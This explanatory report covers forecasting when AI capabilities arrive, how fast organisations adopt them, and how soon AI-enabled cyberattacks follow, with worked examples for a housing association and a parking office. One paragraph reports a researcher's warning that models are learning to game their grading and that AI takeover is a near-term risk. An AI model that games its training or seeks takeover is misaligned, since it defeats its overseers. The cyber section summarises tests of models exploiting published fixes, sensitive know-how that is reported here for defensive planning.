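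In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. She reasons that progress also comes from growing computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times faster to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas would also run out faster, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

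The effect on an organisation's lead time depends on whether the acceleration continues. Suppose one capability is two years away at the old pace and another is ten years away. If the pace doubles once and stays at that level, they arrive in one year and five years. If it starts at double the old pace and doubles again every six months, they arrive in about seven and a half months and eighteen months. Continued acceleration therefore brings the nearer capability forward by about four and a half months and the distant one by about three and a half years. An organisation that has postponed a problem because it seems a decade away stands to lose more preparation time than one already working on a problem expected next year.

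It is not yet known whether such a feedback loop can sustain itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, each improvement adds research labour, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The best available estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

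Other bottlenecks may well slow AI progress. Experiments need computing power, some research tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more no matter how clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed, and they have almost no evidence on which tasks will be hard to automate. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even very fast research would not speed up a court's procurement or a hospital's staff training, so adoption could still take years.

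### A second measure of speed

OpenAI published different evidence in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for tracking pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

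Nobody has a formula that turns a given loss into a capability such as auditing a company's accounts, so a seven times faster fall in loss does not make every capability arrive seven times sooner. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

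The cause of the faster fall is also in dispute. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. In that case, the fall should slow once the company has caught up. If AI-assisted research is the cause, the fall could continue at the same rate or speed up. Broader capability indices show no matching change in trend. METR's staff suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)). For now, the loss data are a reason to give early dates more weight, but they are not enough to forecast a specific date.

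### Surveys, crowds and warnings

Other forecasts come from asking people. The median forecasts in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, but the survey is now too old to use for planning.

The median forecast for the arrival of AGI on the crowd forecasting platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Metaculus needs definite criteria to settle its questions, and these are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which makes the forecast date earlier. The 2033 forecast was made before the November evidence.

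Experts can disagree widely on the same question. In a 2025 panel, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance. AI has since solved at least one, fourteen years before 2040.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that models are rewarded for high scores in training and are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's judgement about a catastrophe, without a numerical probability, so an organisation cannot use it to predict when AI will be able to do a particular task. But it shows that a well-informed researcher takes seriously the possibility of very capable AI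 before the end of 2029.

RAND's review explains why none of these methods deserves much trust on its own. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of AGI has yet come due, so nobody can check whether events given a 50% chance happen half the time. Crowds have a good record on short, well-defined questions, but that may not carry over to an unprecedented event many years away. Survey respondents have tended to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years regardless of when they were asked, although the data are limited. Models based on computing power make their assumptions explicit, but those assumptions quickly become outdated. In 2020, the best-known model gave a median date of about 2050, and versions with newer data give about 2030.

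The review still considers the direction of change informative, because surveys, crowd forecasts and models have all moved towards earlier dates. However, recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Cotra's January forecast was too cautious, while events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Sarma and colleagues also think a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause a long stall, which planners would overlook if they simply moved every forecast earlier.

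### What a training delay changes

These dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

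The effect is small, probably in part because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime and its competitors keep training. The parking office would gain far more time, three months, by bringing its March meeting forward to December.

A slowdown across the whole industry could matter more. Pachocki proposes limits on pretraining loss that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that companies might get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Until companies adopt binding limits, planners can treat a long pause as one possible reason the capabilities might arrive late, but shouldn't count on one.

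### A range for a named capability

AI will be able to do some kinds of software work sooner than others. The estimates below start from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and METR's doubling time of 131 days, then use Redwood Research's ratios to adjust for how easily someone can check the work.

| Named capability, at 50% success | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| A month-long software project with easy, cheap checks | Already here |
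| A month-long project like METR's test tasks | June 2027 |
| A month-long project typical of internal work at an AI company | October 2027 to January 2028 |

These dates are rough because the horizon is so uncertain and the ratios may change. They also assume that AI research does not accelerate further. An organisation that needs 80% success would have to add most of another year if its tasks followed the hypothetical curve above. Still, the table shows that "AI can do a month of programming" in a manager's plan could describe a capability that already exists or one that is more than a year away.

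Most office work has no published trend in AI performance, so an organisation has to start with its own test. A housing association could take a hundred old repair complaints, remove the outcomes, and count how often a current model reaches the decision that experienced officers would defend. If the model does as well as the officers, the capability already exists and only adoption remains. If it does not, the association can repeat the test with later models to see how fast the gap closes.

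Published forecasts can then supply the early and late dates. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI may automate all white-collar work before 2028, that would include handling repair complaints, so the end of 2027 is a reasonable early date. The Metaculus median of 2033 can serve as the late date, though the capability could arrive after that. The association's plan might then read: "AI may be able to decide repair complaints as well as our officers by the end of 2027 and probably will by 2030, but it might not until after 2033." The middle date is the association's own judgement, which it should revise when the test results change.

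## Estimating the delay between capability and widespread use

An AI system that can decide repair complaints has no effect on tenants until a landlord uses it. This wait, the adoption lag, is probably harder to forecast than the capability. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), his predictions about the technology proved very accurate, but he has conceded that those about its social effects were mostly wrong.

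The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts experts on AI and work into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes. One of their main disputes is how much barriers to adoption matter.

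### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, made the best-known argument for a long lag in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades even if AI research becomes extremely fast. In a slide presentation with the same title, Narayanan divides the path to those effects into four stages and explains what slows each one.

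| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Models that are capable but unreliable |
| Early use | People who build simple apps with AI | Learning, safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each user | Reorganisation, laws, social norms |

The second stage takes time because a test score doesn't show that a product is useful. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. In the third stage, users find out what the product is good for and where it fails. The fourth stage takes longest because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change.

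Electrifying factories brought little advantage at first. Steam-powered factories had one large central power plant, and the large gains came once owners realised that electricity could power many small, specialised machines around the building, as Narayanan and his interviewer discussed at the technology publisher O'Reilly. Owners had to redesign their factories to get these gains, and better motors alone would not have been enough. The IMF (2025) expects that AI, like steam, electricity and computing, will need new ways of organising work before it reaches its full potential.

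Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. The program AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because they had to learn on real roads and each round of testing had to be safe before developers could expand it. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Lab vs. Life*.

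Even an AI tool that works may not eliminate the job. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides cite forecasts that radiology will grow for decades, although apparently no one has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

AI may also speed up a part of the work that causes little of the delay. Suppose a planning permit takes twenty weeks, two of which an officer spends writing the decision. If AI writes it instantly, the applicant still waits eighteen weeks for consultations and committee meetings. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is typical of highly regulated work, where earlier technology has already brought most of the easy gains. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

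They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's recent estimate that AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic weakens this part of their case. It does less to weaken their main argument, which concerns adoption.

### The case for a shorter lag

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors. A doctor who types a treatment plan into a chatbot and asks for objections does none of this, and may not tell the hospital.

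The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The studies must have asked different questions or reached different doctors. A hospital would learn more from an anonymous survey of its own staff than from either figure.

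AI can also reach people through software they already use. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. Narayanan presented this as proof that habits change slowly. But when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply without users having to learn anything. An organisation's software suppliers can shorten its delay in adopting AI in the same way, sometimes before its managers have discussed it.

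As Sarma and colleagues noted, very capable systems may also do part of the integration themselves by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expects human-level AI to be much easier to integrate than a new employee, because it could read a company's documents and messages within minutes, and the company could copy a system that had already proved itself. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy immediately. The comparison has limits, because even a highly skilled surgeon trained abroad normally needs a licence before operating.

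New firms have no old structure to change. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else. Economists call the replacement of old firms by new ones Schumpeterian displacement. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the financial firm Citadel Securities that even if AI speeds up its own development, businesses need not adopt it at the same accelerating pace. That is plausible for an established bank, but its customers can move to a new competitor much faster than the bank can reorganise. New competitors still need capital, licences and trust, so they can replace old firms faster in bookkeeping than in banking.

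### When slow uptake means missing capability

Contrary to the usual explanation, Patel thinks uptake has been slow because AI still lacks abilities companies need, above all the ability to learn a particular workplace's habits from experience. In December 2025, he expected human-level learning of this kind to take another five to ten years.

If he is right, part of the apparent adoption lag exists because the necessary capability arrived later than assumed. For example, landlords may have had AI tools for three years and barely used them because the tools could not learn how a particular landlord handles damp or broken lifts. A tool that can learn this may spread quickly, so a housing association that expects the same slow uptake could have less time to prepare than it thinks.

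People who tried a tool and gave it up can usually explain why. They may say that they had to explain everything again each time, which suggests a missing capability, or that the legal department wouldn't approve the tool, which suggests a barrier that a better model may not remove.

### Trying AI, using it and reorganising around it

The best regular measure of business AI use is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers about every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

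US Census Bureau figures on AI use from before and after November 2025 are not comparable, because the survey question changed. The Bureau had asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and the share that did rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the share jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function. Part of the rise from 3.7% to 24.6% therefore reflects the new wording rather than wider adoption.

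The figure also depends on whether researchers count firms or people. A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms had 32% of the employees. In October 2026, AI use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. Surveys of individuals give higher figures still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025.

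Economists from the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and other institutions have produced a large, though unofficial, source of data for Europe. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

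AI companies can observe use of their products directly, without relying on anyone's memory. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) draws on conversations with Claude and on business use through the company's programming interface, which lets firms build the model into their own software. It finds that use is concentrated in a few regions and tasks. However, a single company's records leave out organisations that do not use its products.

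The report also notes that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* agrees that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count anyone who has access to AI or has tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but apparently took about a year to add another 100 million. Much of this dispute arises because the figures measure different levels of use.

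| Level of use | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has tried it | American adults who used generative AI, August 2024 | 40% |
| Uses it regularly | American firms that used AI in the past two weeks, autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| Uses it regularly | Executives' average use in four countries | 1.5 hours a week |
| Uses it across the business | American firms with AI in four or more functions, winter 2025–26 | About 8% |

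The last figure combines two of Bonney and colleagues' results. Of the 18% of firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing, strategy or IT. The other 43%, about 8% of all firms, used it in four or more. Even these firms may not have reorganised, because staff in four departments can all use a chatbot without anyone's job changing. None of these surveys measures reorganisation directly.

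Staff also use AI that their employers have not adopted. In the same study, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, but only 18% used it in a business function. A manager who looks only at official purchases will therefore date the start of adoption too late.

Firms' plans are a useful short-range forecast of AI use. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use had reached about that level by the end of June. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the figure in early October was 24.6%. A trade association could ask its members the same question to get a rough forecast for its industry.

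Longer forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the adoption curve. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, half of American firms will use it in October 2029. If the share follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, with a ceiling of 100%, half will use it in December 2028. In both forecasts, a firm counts as using AI if it has used it for any purpose within a two-week period, whether to write a slogan or to automate its accounts.

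### Effects on jobs and output

Most firms have seen little effect from AI so far. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the past six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms used AI then.

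These answers are managers' own judgements, and managers may not count a vacancy they never advertised as an effect of AI. The Census results also end in February, so they cannot show the effect of models released since.

Bonney and colleagues' findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between early use and adaptation. Firms that had put AI into their business functions, or had invested in their operations to use it, tended to have shrinking workforces. After accounting for this, the researchers found no such link between job losses and workers' use of AI in individual tasks. This is only a correlation, and firms that were already cutting staff may have been keener to automate. Still, it suggests that organisations would learn more from watching which competitors rebuild their operations around AI than from counting how many have bought chatbot subscriptions.

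The executives expect more change in the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees instead expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Small effects today are poor evidence about the size of later ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that the data fit both slow integration and the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which results stay flat or dip while firms invest in new ways of working, then improve. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) argues similarly, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that gradual early effects do not prove AI will follow the course of past technologies. A planner can use the figures to describe the present, but would need other grounds to assume that 2029 will look like 2026.

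### Public agencies

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American federal government is falling behind companies in adopting AI and may later adopt it in a rush. Agencies lack technical staff, use old computer systems and face burdensome legal requirements, and their employees gain little by taking a risk on something new. Companies adopt AI faster because competition forces them to, and the expertise and profit they gain make further adoption easier.

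A gap in capability can grow even when the delay stays constant. Suppose that AI tools double in usefulness every year and an agency stays two years behind the companies it regulates. When the companies' tools score 4 on some scale of usefulness, the agency's tools score 1. A year later the scores are 8 and 2, so the gap has doubled from 3 to 6, although the agency is still two years behind.

Vaintrob expects pressure to build until a crisis or a new political priority makes agencies adopt AI quickly. They would then have less time for testing and security, and would probably buy more powerful systems from fewer suppliers. She wants them to start earlier so they can learn on systems that do less harm when they fail.

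Adopting AI hastily now carries some of the same dangers. People who control a government's AI systems could manipulate its decisions, agencies could sacrifice reliability for speed, and officials could come to depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee. Vaintrob accepts these objections and recommends a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies drop burdensome ones in an emergency. Narayanan describes the same problem as a balance between hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy.

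Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026) reports that 41 agencies disclosed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. That was 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, though clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the growth. Among uses whose status was given, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total. Large agencies averaged 211 uses and small ones five, so no single estimate of the adoption lag fits the whole government.

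Budgets are one reason pilots get stuck. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

Slow adoption has not made agencies careful. An AI use is "high-impact" if it serves as the main basis for important decisions, and more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was limiting the risks. This weakens the idea that delay makes adoption safer, though it also shows how little protection there might be if adoption were rushed.

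The rush remains a prediction, since Brookings found rapid growth from a low base rather than a sudden switch. A charity that depends on a small agency's grants should still consider both slow and sudden adoption. Without pressure, the agency might take five years to automate its grant decisions, but after a scandal about delays it might try to do so within months.

### Does society need five to ten years?

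One argument for slowing AI development is that firms and governments need five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT, because the economy as a whole can adjust only at a limited rate. Students spend three to six years at university, employees change jobs every five to ten years, and large government projects take two to ten. If a stronger model arrives before society has absorbed the last one, the argument goes, it adds disruption but little benefit. On this view, OpenAI could have held back GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, until between 2028 and 2033 without loss to society.

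The estimate of five to ten years is an intuition based on these timescales, which do not measure how long adaptation takes. If employees change jobs every five to ten years, at different times, 10% to 20% of posts change hands each year. An employer can therefore begin to reshape its workforce in the first year.

Organisations don't have to adopt each model in turn. A firm that adopts AI in 2026 can start with the models available then, much as some countries built mobile networks without first laying telephone lines everywhere. A better model can also bring benefits long before society has finished adjusting to it. For example, a programmer can use it the day it is released.

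Five to ten years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is late 2027 to late 2032. Four years in, about a quarter of American firms use AI regularly and few report any effect on jobs, which is consistent with slow absorption. The range is a reasonable rough guide to how long large institutions need to reorganise, but clients can change their behaviour much sooner, as the surge in AI-written letters to the British member of parliament showed.

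### Choosing an adoption lag

An organisation cannot estimate the adoption lag for a particular disruption from national averages. It has to decide who would have to adopt AI for the disruption to occur, how many of them, and how extensively they would have to use it. For example, fraud requires only one capable criminal, and clients only need to try a chatbot when they have a complaint, but a competitor that wants to halve its prices probably has to reorganise.

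Adoption of a new AI capability is usually slow if it needs someone's permission, if a mistake could injure somebody or lead to a lawsuit, or if several departments have to change together. It is fast if one person can start with software they already have and benefit the same day.

The separate delays can then be combined into a total. Delays add up when steps must happen one after another. If several steps are all required but can happen at the same time, the total is the delay of the slowest step, and if the disruption could arrive by several independent routes, it is the delay of the fastest route.

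In the last section's example, a housing association judged that by the end of 2027 AI might decide repair complaints as well as its officers do. It could estimate three disruptions as follows (the figures are invented).

| Disruption | Who must adopt | Delays | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints take more reading time than the officers have | Tenants | Habit only, and many already use chatbots | March 2028 |
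| An outside firm offers the same decisions at half the cost | One new firm and a few landlords | 6 months to build the product, 12 to win contracts | Mid-2029 |
| The association reorganises its own team | The association | 6 months until a product exists, 6 for a trial, 24 for new roles and appeal rules | End of 2030 |

The first date doesn't depend on the 2027 capability, because chatbots can already write complaints. The association estimates it from its own records. Average reading time per complaint rose from 30 minutes in June 2026 to 36 in December, and the officers cannot cope with more than 51. If reading time keeps rising by six minutes every half-year, it will reach that limit fifteen months after December.

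For the other two, the association should ask which delays a better AI system would remove. Agents might halve the time needed to build the product and run the trial, but this would only shorten the reorganisation from thirty-six months to thirty, because new roles and appeal rules take up most of it. The outside firm's lag could shrink much more. If its results were so good that landlords signed within three months, and agents had built the product in three, the offer would arrive in mid-2028.

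Capability dates and adoption lags are related. If AI can decide complaints as early as 2027, progress will probably have been fast in general, and systems that learn quickly may also be easier to install. The association should therefore pair the early capability date with a short lag when estimating how soon the outside firm could appear. A late capability date does not necessarily mean a long lag, because landlords would have had years to digitise their records and get used to simpler tools.

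## Estimating when AI-enabled attacks will arrive

An attacker's use of AI can disrupt an organisation that has adopted none itself. A parking office without a single AI tool can lose its drivers' addresses and card details to a criminal who downloaded one last week. The slow steps in the last section, such as winning contracts and rewriting appeal rules, drop out of the lead time, and two shorter waits take their place:

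lead time = (capability date − today) + open-weight lag + time attackers take to use the model

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run in private. People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. None of this is possible with an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. Some attackers buy access to closed models from illegal resellers instead of waiting for an open-weight version.

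### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) calls the limited time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that training the best model of the day becomes more expensive every year, but reaching any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A criminal who wants to break into a town hall's network needs only a fixed level of ability, so he can wait for the price to fall. Toner concludes that governments could keep such abilities from criminals indefinitely only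 through ever more intrusive controls, and that they should use the buffer to strengthen defences instead.

Developers lengthen the buffer when they keep strong models private for a while, because this delays attacks. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start preparing as soon as they know that a capability is coming. A parking office cannot control when developers release their models, but it can follow published tests of closed models to learn which capabilities criminals will have next.

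Toner allows that the buffer may be too short, because several threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Letting an existing model use more tokens (short pieces of text) can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million.

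Bernardi and colleagues group the steps defenders can take in the time available into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and remedying their effects. Their examples below cover attacks on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

| | Purpose | Examples | Has to work before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make an attack harder or riskier to attempt | Better detection of intruders, international agreements on prosecution | Attackers start using the capability |
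| Defend | Stop an attempt from succeeding | AI-assisted defence, networks for sharing warnings | The first serious attempt |
| Remedy | Limit the damage | Spare equipment, rapid repair plans, compensation | The damage spreads |

Remedies depend least on a good forecast, because the same remedy can work after different kinds of disruption. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand can do so after an AI-enabled attack, an ordinary attack or a flood.

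### How long the buffer lasts

In October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, Barry reports that it scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

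Defenders had less than six to seven months, because that estimate counts to October and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Closed models had passed GLM-5.3's score in April, so anyone could download a model with that level of ability about four months after it first appeared.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how the lag at an open model's release differs from the lag measured later. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a public closed model had matched its score on an index of general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An organisation estimating when attackers will get a capability should use the lag at release.

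Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own cybersecurity tests in summer 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open models were four to seven months behind the most advanced models, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The lag was four to five months on short tasks. In a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was nearly seven months behind, though no staff were defending the network.

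| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, counted to October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months (about 4 at release) |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, counted to 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months (about 2 at release) |

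Open models seem to trail somewhat further in cybersecurity than in general ability, but the difference is small compared with the variation between models. In Raschka's figures, the lag in general ability at release ranges from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. If open models match them four to seven months later, attackers will be able to download that level of ability between February and May 2027. With a lag as short as Kimi's, this could happen this month. An eleven-month measure started today would not be ready until November 2027, after that window, so organisations have to begin their longer projects based on a forecast, before the closed model exists.

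Attackers also need to afford many attempts. At list prices, AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run at home, on consumer graphics chips, match the best models of a given time within a year.

### Days to install a fix

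The buffer is measured in months, but once attackers have the capability, the race to exploit or patch each flaw takes days. A published fix gives attackers information about the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to produce a working attack on the Firefox browser in under two days, for about $1,000 in computing power. It succeeded against all six versions they tested, after they had spent about $100,000 on preparation and experiments. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Both browsers now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow.

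Most organisations take far longer to install fixes. The American telecommunications company Verizon found in its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Official deadlines are shorter. Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme, allows 14 days for serious flaws, and a 2021 directive gave American federal agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws. If attackers need only two days to prepare, an organisation that takes the full two weeks still leaves them twelve days to attack.

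Suppose the parking office installs all its fixes on the first day of each month. If makers publish fixes evenly through the month and attackers need two days after each release to exploit the flaw, the office is open to attack for an average of 13 days per fix. Installing fixes weekly would cut this to about two days. Approval alone may take longer than two days, so working harder each time a fix appears won't be enough. The office has to use the buffer to change its routine, for example by switching on automatic updates.

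The number of fixes is also growing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has urged organisations to act now.

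Installing updates quickly also carries risks, because an untested update can stop a hospital scanner or a factory line. Hospitals and factories may do better to disconnect such equipment from the internet than to shorten testing.

### Autumn 2026 as a test

The events of 2026 give a rough check on the estimate of four to seven months. Closed models became much better at hacking in April. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, in August. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise therefore began about five months after the closed models improved and one month after GLM-5.3 was released.

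The order of events fits the buffer theory but doesn't prove it. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined widely available hacking software with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers who bought resold access didn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The software, which its developers intended for security testing, may have mattered more than any particular model. The NCSC has not published a count of attacks that would separate these causes.

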